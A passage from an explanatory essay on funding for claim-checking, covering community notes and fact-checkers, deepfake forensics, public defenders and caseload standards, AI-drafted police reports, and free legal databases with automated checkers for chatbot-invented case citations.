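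Mündges, who argues the fact-checkers' side, compares Meta's 50,000 American notes in a year and a half with the 49.34 million European labels. The figures come from different markets, and only the European one counts every copy of a claim. The comparison still shows how much it matters that labels are applied to copies, since under Meta's notes each duplicate post needs its own note and its own round of ratings.

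The need for agreement also lets opponents block a note. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. During the 2024 Southport riots in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts on X, one of which got a note, according to research the Oversight Board received.

Notes also depend on the organisations they are replacing. The Oversight Board reports that professional fact-checkers are among the sources X's notes cite most. A volunteer can write a note in 20 minutes partly because somebody else spent two days on the article it links to, and Meta paid for many such articles.

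Arora and colleagues tested whether one note could serve several posts, as a professional fact-check does. They took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in the last week of May 2026 and searched for them on Bluesky, a smaller network. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts, and in nearly half of those cases the note already existed when the Bluesky post appeared. Their software found about 70% of the matching posts, but 27% of the posts it picked were not real matches and would have received a note that didn't belong there. A person would still have to approve each match, which is much quicker than writing and rating a new note.

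### What corrections change

Experiments show that fact checks change what people believe, at least for a while. In a study published in 2021, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments on fact-checkers' warning labels. The labels cut belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about a quarter. They also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though less well.

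People in experiments see the correction straight away, but the median note on X appears 18.1 hours after the post. Laprevotte cites studies in which a note, once it appeared, cut resharing of a misleading post on X by 45–62%. Arora and colleagues put the average time for a post to collect half of its reposts at 6.25 hours. If the remaining reposts keep halving at that rate, about 87% have already happened when the median note appears. Cutting the other 13% by 45–62% removes only 6–8% of the total.

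By the same arithmetic, a professional check that arrives after four days does almost nothing to limit sharing of the original post, but it can still reduce sharing of later copies. If half the copies of a false story appear after the check, and a label cuts sharing of those by a quarter, total sharing falls by about an eighth, not counting any further drop from Meta showing the posts to fewer people. Labelling the copies requires software that recognises them and a platform willing to run it. Meta doesn't reduce the distribution of a post because it has a community note.

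Corrections seem to have less effect on people who post falsehoods. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users who wrote 29,049 misleading posts that received a visible note with users who wrote 28,886 similar posts whose notes were never shown publicly. The visible notes made no detectable difference to how many misleading posts users wrote afterwards. A review of earlier research, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), reports that people who see notes later write more reliable posts. The two findings concern different people, since most people who see a note did not write the post.

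### A shared desk for suspected deepfakes

Small organisations cannot do some checks, however much time they have. More than six in ten of the organisations in the IFCN survey had ten or fewer full-time employees, and half called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge. Few of them would have enough work for an audio forensics specialist, and fewer could afford one.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers send in suspicious recordings, and specialists in forensics and AI-generated media assess them. In its pilot, the Force used about 40 researchers and commercial experts to analyse dozens of clips, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. It chose six cases involving elections or human rights for deeper investigation. Audio proved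 harder to judge than video. The Force also takes recordings that someone has dismissed as fake, so it can confirm that evidence is genuine.

A detection program would cost much less than 40 experts, but it often isn't enough. In 36% of the cases that WITNESS analysed, some of the most advanced tools failed to give a reliable result, often because compression had removed detail from the recording or the tools had been trained on too few similar examples. According to WITNESS (2025), the tools do very well on a clear video of one person talking to the camera without background noise, but few of the recordings sent for checking are like that. A tool can also give a confident score on a recording it can't judge, so someone has to know when not to trust the score.

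The Force promises a timely assessment but sets no deadline. It takes some of the most difficult cases, and WITNESS's *Expression of interest* form says it can add members only as far as its own resources and its partners' capacity allow. If each of 40 experts gave two hours a week and each clip took ten hours of work in all, the Force could handle about 400 clips a year, less than one for each project in the Duke census. The real number is probably lower, because the experts have other jobs and long, realistic AI videos have become harder to analyse. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, which draws on the Force's cases, says detection is still falling behind.

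*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on the war in Sudan, finds that the greatest obstacle for Beam Reports and other Sudanese fact-checkers is reaching the people who saw the fakes. Their reports reach far fewer people than the fakes do.

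## Public defenders as publicly paid checkers

Fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and nobody has to pay them to check any particular one. In American criminal courts, a defendant who could go to prison has a right to a lawyer, who can check the prosecution's claims. If the defendant can't afford a lawyer, the government has to provide one, even though it is also making the accusation. The lawyer may be a *public defender*, who works on salary for an office that represents such defendants, or a private lawyer whom a court appoints for a single case.

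### The right to a lawyer and to an expert

The modern right to an appointed lawyer comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). Florida had charged Clarence Earl Gideon with breaking into a poolroom to commit a minor crime. He couldn't afford a lawyer and asked the trial judge to appoint one, but Florida law allowed this only for defendants facing the death penalty. Gideon had to defend himself and was convicted.

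The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Gideon, and part of its reasoning was economic. It noted that governments spend vast sums on prosecuting people and that few defendants with money fail to hire the best lawyer they can get. It took this as a sign that both governments and defendants regard lawyers as "necessities, not luxuries". Gideon was then retried before the same judge in the same courtroom, this time with an appointed lawyer, and was acquitted, according to Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, a website about landmark cases.

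Much of a defence lawyer's work is checking. The lawyer compares the police report with the video, questions witnesses, and asks whether a laboratory result shows what the prosecutor says it does. But the lawyer checks for one side only and has no duty to point out evidence that helps the prosecution.

Some evidence needs a specialist to assess it. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state must provide a psychiatrist's help to defendants who can't pay for it, if they show early on that their sanity at the time of the offence will probably be a significant issue. Justice Thurgood Marshall saw an "extremely high" risk of wrong decisions without this help, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported, because the psychiatrist examines the defendant, testifies, and helps the lawyer prepare to question the prosecution's witnesses. The Court rejected the objection that this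 would cost too much, since 41 states and the federal courts already provided some such help.

*Ake* entitles poor defendants to the "basic tools" of a defence, but a state need not buy everything a richer defendant could. The minimum a state must spend on checking therefore depends on the case, not the defendant's savings. The ruling concerned psychiatrists, and lawyers have had to argue with judges over whether it covers other kinds of expert.

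Most people accused of serious crimes qualify for a free lawyer. About 95% of murder defendants in Philadelphia can't afford one (Anderson and Heaton, 2012, *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make*). Taxpayers cover the cost. In the 100 largest counties, local governments paid 68.8% of it in 1999 and states paid 25.3%. Pennsylvania left the whole cost to its counties, and in Philadelphia the money came out of the court's own budget, where it competed with funding for probation officers and treatment courts. People in most civil cases, such as the self-represented litigants described earlier, have no right to a free lawyer.

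### A near-random test in Philadelphia

A lawyer's effect on a case is usually hard to measure because defendants with different cases end up with different lawyers. Philadelphia's way of assigning murder cases largely removes this problem. From April 1993, a court clerk logged murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer and sent every fifth one to the Defender Association, the city's public defender office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton compared 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups had similar ages, neighbourhoods and criminal records.

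Many defendants later changed lawyers. Some hired their own, and the Defender Association had to give up others because of conflicts of interest, for instance when it had already represented a witness in the same case. By the formal arraignment, only 59.2% of the people assigned to public defenders still had one, while 15.5% of those assigned to private lawyers had moved to a public defender. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared people by their original assignment. Of those assigned to public defenders, 19.5% received life sentences, against 26.2% of those assigned to private lawyers, a gap of 6.7 points. Because the assignment changed the share who had a public defender by only 43.7 points, they scaled up the gap. Dividing 6.7 by 0.437 gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points in the chance of a life sentence from having a public defender.

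The table shows their preferred estimates, which also adjust for age, charges and criminal record.

| Outcome | People assigned private lawyers | Change with a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years lower |
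| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher |

The drop in murder convictions has the weakest evidence of the large effects. Without the adjustments it is 5 points, which could be chance, and the 11-point figure is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes at once. The fall in life sentences also appears when Anderson and Heaton compare people accused in the same case. Anderson worked for the Defender Association as a federal defender from 1996 to 2004, though in a different unit, and lawyers were assigned by the clerk's log.

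The two kinds of lawyer started with much the same mix of defendants, so about as many people in each group should have deserved life sentences. One group received them far more often, so some people must have received the wrong sentence, although the data can't show who was guilty. The study compares two kinds of publicly paid lawyer, so it doesn't measure how much having a lawyer helps compared with having none.

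Pay probably explains part of the difference. Private lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Extra hours of preparation earned them nothing. In federal murder cases where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors weren't authorized to seek it, the median preparation time was 436 hours. For that many hours, $2,000 comes to less than $5 an hour.

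Public defenders had salaries and spent more time with their clients. Anderson and Heaton think this helped them persuade clients to plead guilty to lesser charges and so avoid a murder conviction. Some private lawyers complained that the defenders pushed too hard for pleas. But if Anderson and Heaton are right, part of the benefit of the extra hours was an accurate opinion that the prosecution's evidence was sound, which is also a useful result of a check.

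Independence probably mattered too. The judges who appointed private lawyers had crowded schedules and paid for the defence out of a shared budget. Private lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert, and those who asked too often might worry about getting their next appointment, although at least one lawyer denied that this affected the work. The public defenders had their own fund for experts.

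Radha Iyengar found that public defenders reduced sentences by 16% in federal court, where private lawyers are paid by the hour, compared with 31% in Philadelphia. This fits the idea that flat fees contributed to longer sentences in Philadelphia, though the federal cases were also less serious.

### Hours needed and hours available

A salary doesn't help if the lawyer has too many clients. The standard caseload limits began as a sketch on a cocktail napkin at a hotel near San Diego in 1972, according to the ABA Journal's *Data-based study offers assignment standards for public defenders*. A national commission adopted them in 1973. They allow a lawyer to take 150 felony cases or 400 misdemeanor cases a year. Stephen Hanlon, a lawyer who campaigns for better standards, says the limits had "no data and no methodology" behind them.

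The *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023) instead estimates the hours that each type of case needs. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own until they roughly agree. The last column below assumes 1,800 working hours a year.

| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases one lawyer can handle in a year |
|---|---|---|
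| Murder | 248 | 7 |
| Sex crime | 167 | 10 |
| Mid-severity felony | 57 | 31 |
| Low-severity felony | 35 | 51 |
| High-severity misdemeanor | 22.3 | 80 |
| Low-severity misdemeanor | 13.8 | 130 |

The *National Public Defense Workload Study* gives a higher limit of 59 low-severity felonies a year, which evidently assumes 2,080 working hours, or 52 weeks of 40 hours with no holidays. The 400 misdemeanors allowed under the 1973 limit would take 8,920 hours if they were all of the more serious kind, which is more than the 8,760 hours in a year. The ABA Journal quotes a press release that attributes the hours needed today partly to social media, phones, surveillance cameras and body cameras. All of these produce evidence easily, and someone on the defence side has to review it.

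33 practitioners estimated these hours. They have some interest in a high number, and Hanlon's own law office took part in the study. The panel did not measure how results change as a lawyer spends more time on a case. But even if its estimates were double the true figures, the 1973 limits would still be too high, because 150 low-severity felonies at 17.5 hours each, half the panel's estimate, would take 2,625 hours.

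Suppose a public defender takes on 20 mid-severity felonies, 30 low-severity felonies and 40 low-severity misdemeanors in a year. The mid-severity felonies need 1,140 hours, the low-severity felonies 1,050 and the misdemeanors 552. That is 2,742 hours in all, and the defender has 1,800. If the defender cuts the time for every case by the same proportion, a low-severity felony gets 23 hours instead of 35. If four officers each recorded three hours of video in one of those felonies, watching all of it once would take 12 hours, about half the time available for the case. Under the 1973 limits, the same defender has a third of a full load of felonies and a tenth of a full load of misdemeanors, so a manager could double the caseload and stay within the limits.

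### Oregon and Los Angeles

In February 2025, 4,117 people in Oregon faced criminal charges without a lawyer. OPB's *Oregon Public Defense Commission has more work to do, audit says* (2026) reports that the number has since fallen by 81%, to 787. Legislators had given the state's defence commission $707 million for two years, 14.8% more than before. In September, the governor was already pointing to a large fall (Merison, *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says*, 2026).

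In February 2026 Oregon's Supreme Court ruled that courts must dismiss the case of anyone who can't get a lawyer in reasonable time. Dismissals shorten the waiting list just as new lawyers do, so the drop in the list may overstate how many people got a lawyer. The ruling makes the state, which brings the charges and sets the defence budget, bear the consequences when no lawyer is available to check its case. Victims also bear some of the consequences when a sound case is dismissed.

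In December the state's auditors reported that the commission can't tell whether its lawyers do the work they bill for, or how well they do it, because it has too little data on workloads and case outcomes. Secretary of State Tobias Read said the service might be excellent or poor, but "there's just no one tracking it". The commission accepted the findings. Anderson and Heaton could make their comparison because Philadelphia's courts recorded who represented each defendant and what happened. Oregon would need similar records to find out what its $707 million buys.

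The ACLU of Southern California, a civil liberties group, applied the 2023 study to Los Angeles County. It calculates that public defenders' caseloads there require at least 4,160 hours a year from each lawyer, twice what a full-time lawyer works in a year without holidays. Many have well over double the study's limit of 59 low-severity felonies. The group campaigns for lower caseloads, and its total depends on the panel's estimates of how long cases take. But even if those estimates were twice the time cases really need, these lawyers would have to work full time without holidays to keep up.

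### Experts that many lawyers share

An office can make its lawyers' limited hours go further by employing specialists they share. Philadelphia's homicide unit had about ten lawyers, three investigators and three mitigation specialists, who research a defendant's life for evidence that supports a lighter sentence. Two lawyers worked on every murder case, so each could catch the other's mistakes, while private lawyers mostly worked alone. One private lawyer described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer comes to believe that the defence is much stronger than it is.

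The Legal Aid Society in New York, a nonprofit organization that employs public defenders, has a digital forensics unit that examines electronic evidence for its lawyers. A lawyer working alone who sees two phones a year has too few cases to justify the cost of a staff examiner and software, and has to hire someone, often after asking a judge for the money. One private lawyer in Philadelphia said in 2001 that courts there would often pay about $500 for an expert, when a good medical expert charged at least $2,500 a day.

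However, an office that checks for many people runs into more conflicts of interest. If it once represented a witness, it can't attack that witness's honesty on behalf of a new client. Some defendants therefore need an outside lawyer and lose access to the office's specialists.

### Police reports that AI drafts

A police report is often the only official record of an incident. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that it influences whether a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, what plea bargain the sides reach, and how they prepare for trial. Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, now writes first drafts of these reports. According to the digital rights group EFF, it feeds the camera's audio, but not the video, to a version of ChatGPT. The officer then fills in bracketed gaps, corrects mistakes and signs the report. Jones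 (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of departments in the state use such tools.

Some mistakes in AI-drafted police reports are easy to spot. In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the draft report said the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post that recounts the case, describes as more worrying a report that says a suspect reached "into" a waistband instead of "toward" it. In Seattle, prosecutors found that Draft One had placed an officer at a crime scene when the officer was not there. In September 2024, the prosecutors told police they would not accept any narrative written with AI help, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*.

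Supervisors are supposed to catch such errors before a report reaches a prosecutor. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues tested this in 2026. They gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above, who had approved reports for an average of 22 years. The ACLU, which opposes the technology, reports that the reviewers did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. The reviewers rated those reports less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but approved both kinds equally often.

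The accuracy result needs some caution. The study used half a dozen measures, and if these were independent, at least one would look this significant by chance about a fifth of the time. The ratings also reflect only how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader. Still, the approval rates were identical, so the supervisors' doubts did not stop the reports, and any errors would pass to the prosecutor and then to the defence.

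Defence lawyers want to see what the software wrote in a police report. Keith Nachbar, who practises in Wyoming, says in the SmarterArticles post that "AI isn't going to be taking the witness stand". A lawyer can ask an officer why a report says "into", but the officer may only have accepted the software's wording. Wyoming has no law that requires police to keep the AI draft or disclose using one. California's public defenders' association sponsored a law on the subject, according to the law firm Lawyers in Lafayette. Since January 2026, police there have had to disclose AI use and keep the first draft so that judges and lawyers can see what the officer changed, as EFF explains. Utah requires a disclaimer and a statement that the officer checked the report.

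San Diego's police banned AI drafting in March 2026, partly because of the California law, according to the defence firm Vista Criminal Law. Disclosure can't help where nobody knows which reports came from the software, and Criminal Legal News reports that some departments have lost track because officers pasted the drafts into their own files.

The police chief in Boulder, Colorado, reported no problems after a year with Draft One and said district attorneys were impressed by the reports, according to the COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports local policing. This is weak evidence that the reports are accurate, because prosecutors who hadn't watched the video would be impressed by a fluent report even if it were wrong.

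Keeping the AI draft costs the police almost nothing, and a defender can compare it with the final report in a few minutes. The comparison shows what the officer changed, but not the errors the officer left in. To find those, the defender has to watch the footage. That was also true when officers wrote every word, so AI drafting doesn't add hours of viewing. It does make skipping the footage riskier, because the gaps and hedges in a tired officer's report used to show a lawyer where to look.

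Software can also help defenders review the footage. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America*, a survey of AI in criminal justice, mentions JusticeText, a program defence lawyers use for this. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data* (Cozier, 2026) proposes an AI system that would organize video, audio and other evidence, and would run inside defenders' offices so that confidential material never leaves them. But a program that searches only transcripts would miss the waistband because, like Draft One, it doesn't analyze the images.

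Prosecutors are also getting faster. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo quote companies that offer to draft possible charges and "turn 1 day" of work "into 1 hour". If prosecutors use the saved time to bring more cases, each new case still needs at least 13.8 hours of a defender's time.

### What other kinds of checking could copy

Under the right to a lawyer, the checking budget depends on what is at stake rather than on the person's wealth. The person with $80 in savings who could not afford to check a $1,000 bill would get a lawyer if the same claim were a criminal charge. A small claims court or a consumer agency could similarly guarantee a check for people below a certain income. It would have to decide which claims are serious enough, as judges do when they apply *Ake*.

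Public defenders' independence from the payer could also be a model for other checkers. Philadelphia's public defenders took public money, but judges could not reward or punish them by giving or withholding future appointments. Fact-checkers who got a third of their income from Meta had less protection, since Meta could end the contract. They would be closer to salaried defenders if they had a fixed budget for several years and the funder had no say in which claims they checked, though the funder could still cut the total.

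Workload caps are easy to copy. A conference could limit each area chair to seven papers, and curl's maintainers did something similar by closing their inbox for July. But a cap only limits how much work each person does, so the remaining papers or reports have to wait, go elsewhere or go unchecked. Oregon's court chose to dismiss cases that wait too long. An editor can likewise refuse an article that nobody has time to check, though this means losing some true ones.

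Outside criminal law, governments usually have no constitutional duty to pay for checking. Defendants in Oregon could go to court when the state failed to provide them with lawyers, because the state and federal constitutions required it to pay for them. A reader can't sue a newspaper for failing to employ a fact-checker, so any guarantee of paid checking in other fields would depend on legislators or donors, who can withdraw it.

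A defender also has one identifiable client, who knows the facts, can point out errors in a report, and has every reason to complain about a lawyer who doesn't read it. By contrast, an invented reference in a medical paper may harm patients who never learn that the paper exists, so nobody can insist on the check. Paying for one client's defence produces a check that mostly helps that client, unless it uncovers evidence about a tool that many police forces use. If one defender's office shows that Draft One tends to make a particular mistake, lawyers in other cities can look for it without repeating the research.

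## Free legal databases and automatic citation checkers

Once someone has collected the decisions for a free legal database, each extra search costs almost nothing, whereas an hour of a public defender's time helps only one client. Lawyers, judges and people suing without a lawyer can all use the database to look up cited cases. Canada has a free database that covers the whole country. The United States has a large free one with gaps, most of which paid services fill.

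### Two ways to publish the law

CanLII, the Canadian Legal Information Institute, is a nonprofit that belongs to the Federation of Law Societies of Canada. The law societies, which license the country's lawyers, fund CanLII from lawyers' annual fees. For illustration, a levy of $40 on each of 100,000 lawyers would raise $4 million a year. Lawyers must pay the fee to practise, so none can use the database and leave the cost to the others. Their fees also fund a tool that helps opponents who have no lawyer.

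*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, describes CanLII's coverage as generally complete for decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal relied on that coverage in 2025 when it wrote that finding out whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Canadian courts also number their own decisions and paragraphs, so a reader can find the tribunal's remark, at paragraph 37 of 2025 HRTO 2715, without buying a publisher's edition.

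American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service holds all of them. PACER, the federal courts' online record system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for one query. The main free alternative is CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that anyone can look up cases there by entering one citation at a time. Developers can submit a whole brief and have every citation in it checked against more than 18 million. A connector also lets several AI assistants search CourtListener instead of relying on memory.

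CourtListener can't yet show whether a later court has overturned a decision. Commercial services called citators do that for subscribers. Free Law Project is building a free citator, which it tests on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before chatbots. CourtListener did not have 2,854 of them, about 10%, mostly because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. So a failed search there is weak evidence that a case is fake. Someone with 30 citations would expect to find three missing, and could spend $300 checking them at $100 a query. At a law library with a subscription, they could check them for only the cost of getting there.

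Anyone can check nearly any recent Canadian case for free on CanLII. Free citation-checking programs can't use the database because CanLII does not allow automated agents, according to a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

### How often chatbots invent cases

Liu and colleagues also tested whether invented citations were disappearing as models improved. They started from real filings that contained such citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT. Each was the default model for free users at some point, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as a hallucination if they found no case or a case with a different name.

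About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were invented, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase from that GPT-4o version to GPT-5.1 is too large to be chance. The experiment produced about 11 citations per document, so at GPT-5.1's rate ten documents would contain about seven invented ones. The true number is probably higher, because newer models put more citations in each document. They also cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

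GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the best newer models do far better on a related task. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai law test published in November, had models answer legal questions from memory and checked every statute section they cited.

| Model | Sections cited that do not exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
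| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |

This test is easier to pass with statutes than with cases. If a law has 400 numbered sections, a wrong guess from 1 to 400 still passes because that section exists. A guessed volume and page in the *Federal Reporter* will rarely be the first page of the right case. Still, near-zero rates over thousands of citations are a real change from 2025, and they fit the fall in new cases that Charlotin sees. How much this helps someone who can't afford a lawyer depends on which model the free service runs.

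### A test for automatic checkers

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test how well software can check citations when people don't. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from the old appeal briefs, and the researchers put errors into half of these by changing citations. The other 300 are one-sentence summaries of real cases, written by AI models for an earlier study, and 258 of them are wrong. The set contains 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them have one of five types of error.

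They then gave GPT-5, a model from August 2025, up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and keep a running list of what it had confirmed. They published their first results in May 2026 and a revised version in June. The last two columns give GPT-5's recall for each type of error.

| Error | Example | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | a volume of "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series nobody publishes | 100% | 100% |
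| Name and citation belong to different cases | *Boone v. Vinson* at the page where *Cinel v. Connick* begins | 97.1% | 100% |
| Case does not support the point | a ruling narrowed to private policies in Kansas | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| Quotation altered | "carve-outs" becomes "exclusions" | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Wrong page | page 511 instead of 514 | 18.2% | 52.8% |

Overall recall was 82.8% in May and 84.4% in June. Without the search tools, GPT-5 caught only 58.2% in the June version, so the tools matter a good deal.

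The perfect score in the first row makes the checker look better than it is. The researchers made those citations by naming series of law reports that don't exist, which a program with a list of real series could reject without any AI. Chatbots usually invent cases in real series. *Varghese*, whose citation belonged to another case, would fall in the second row, where GPT-5 also did very well. The benchmark has no fakes with made-up Westlaw numbers, because the researchers didn't alter any citation that CourtListener couldn't find. Those may be the hardest for a free tool, since it can't distinguish real ones from invented ones.

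Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on page references to a lack of access. Lawyers cite the page numbers of commercial editions, which free copies of a decision often leave out. A checker can then confirm that a sentence appears in the decision but not that it appears on page 514. Courts could fix this at little cost by numbering the paragraphs of their decisions, as Canadian courts do.

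But access can't be the whole explanation. About 80% of the decisions that the AI agents retrieved had both usable text and page numbers, so a careful checker could have used them. With the same database, Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 18.9% of the wrong page numbers and GPT-5 caught 52.8%. These percentages are rough because the test contains only about 50 such errors.

GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or between four and five per citation. The old briefs averaged about 87 citations each, so checking a full brief of average length would take nearly 400 steps at that rate. The longest had more than 1,000 citations.

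### What a flag is worth

If a court receives 10,000 citations and 1% are false, a checker with 83% recall catches 83 of the 100 false ones. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 sound ones, it raises 198 false alarms. About 70% of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies about 98% of the citations correctly.

The 2% false alarm rate is an assumption, and the Princeton results suggest it is too low. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the real citations that CourtListener lacks. Since CourtListener lacks about 10% of real citations, these errors alone produce a false alarm rate of about 2.5%.

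Most of GPT-5's false alarms had other causes. Only 40.8% of its flags in the June version were right. Liu and colleagues ran the test on 30% of the benchmark, a portion that should contain about 1,350 citations, 332 of them with errors. GPT-5 would have caught about 280 of these errors and raised about 690 flags in all, so about 410 flags were wrong. That is 40 for every 100 sound citations, though one citation can receive several flags because the checker also judges quotations and summaries. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, with the newer Opus 4.8 model. It caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right, or about six false flags per 100 sound citations.

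The table applies these rates to the 10,000 citations. The last column assumes that a person needs five minutes to deal with each flag.

| Checker | Recall | False flags per 100 sound citations | True flags | False flags | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 83% | 2 | 83 | 198 | 23 |
| GPT-5, counting only cases missing from CourtListener | 84% | 2.5 | 84 | 248 | 28 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 6 | 63 | 594 | 55 |
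| GPT-5, all false flags | 84% | 40 | 84 | 3,960 | 337 |

Reading all 10,000 citations by hand at the same speed would take 833 hours. Even the worst of these checkers more than halves the work. Claude Code removes over 90% of it but misses 37 of the 100 false citations. The software is useful for deciding what a clerk should read first, but it is not accurate enough for a court to reject filings based on its results alone. With a 2% false alarm rate, a third of honest briefs with 20 citations would get at least one false flag.

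Some correct flags also point to innocent mistakes. In briefs that lawyers wrote years before ChatGPT, GPT-5 found more than ten errors that the researchers had not planted, such as "Shervin" for "Shevin" and volume 216 for volume 276. That is roughly one citation in 100, the same as the share of false citations assumed above. A person has to tell the innocent mistakes from the false citations.

*Is this Citation on Point?* swapped the cases behind real citations for different ones, and fourteen models caught 93–100% of the swaps. A swapped case is probably easier to notice than a summary with a few words changed, since it may be about a different subject. Two master's students at Georgia Tech built a free, open-source checker that looks up each case and judges whether it supports the text. They tried it on 26 court filings with false citations, and it takes about eight minutes per document,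 according to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). The announcement gives no recall or false alarm rate. The checker can use some small models that run on a laptop, which would keep the cost near zero for a solo lawyer.

### Who uses a free database

Canada offers a rough test of whether free access is enough. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (2026), Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator in Toronto, found 111 published Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 10, 2026 in which judges remarked on cases they could not find. The decisions came from 42 courts and tribunals, with seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Together they mention at least 211 nonexistent cases. In 82 of the decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had produced the fakes.

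Self-represented litigants filed the fictitious cases in 87 of the 111 decisions, or 78%. Any of them could have looked the cases up on CanLII for free. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker, so he has an interest in the problem looking serious, but I find his explanation convincing. A chatbot's list of cases looks professional, and someone without legal training has no reason to suspect it. Ontario now makes parties certify that every case they cite is authentic, but a person who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases will sign in good faith.

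The count of 111 Canadian decisions doesn't measure how much CanLII helps, because a person who looks up a chatbot's cases, finds nothing and deletes them never appears in a decision. Free access also makes fakes easier for judges to catch, which raises the count. The United States has about eight times Canada's population, so the Canadian count corresponds very roughly to 900 American decisions, not far below the 1,058 that UNC Law Library counted. The dates and methods differ, but the comparison provides no evidence that free access has made fake cases much rarer.

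Access to free legal databases also doesn't help someone who ignores a failed search, as Schwartz did with *Varghese*. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts add a warning about invented cases, and an easy way to check for them, to the guides they already give people without lawyers. New Jersey's guide of December 2024 had nothing about AI.

### Checking at the point of filing

A court could run a citation checker on every filing it receives, but no court seems to have published results from doing so. The nearest example Liu and colleagues give is in Los Angeles County, where the court has worked with Stanford on AI tools that look for defects in requests for default judgments. Those requests are a sensible place to start, because the audit of California default judgments described earlier found many defects.

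Los Angeles and Riverside are also testing an AI "clerk" from Learned Hand, but it drafts orders and research memos for judges and doesn't screen what lawyers file. Riverside's test costs $10,000. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the company tests for accuracy but has not published the results.

In February 2026, South Korea's courts added a function to their public website that confirms whether a case number exists, and they gave judges a guidebook with prompts for checking citations with AI. They have also secured 16.1 billion won ($10.6 million) for their own AI system, according to Lee (2026), in *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms*. None of this checks filings automatically when they arrive. One Seoul judge told Lee that the work takes longer now because "I have to go through each cited case". Another said judges lose time because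 a citation they can't find may only contain a typo.

In October 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges. About 80% of those handling civil, family and administrative cases had come across false or nonexistent precedents, and nearly 92% of respondents wanted institutional measures against them, according to IANS's *About 80 pct of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026). The 80% figure covers any past experience, so it doesn't show whether the lookup has helped since February.

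American courts have mostly left the checking to filers. In November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit began requiring a human review of every filing that uses AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) calls the move unprecedented. The rule costs the court nothing to adopt, but someone still has to notice when a filer has skipped the review.

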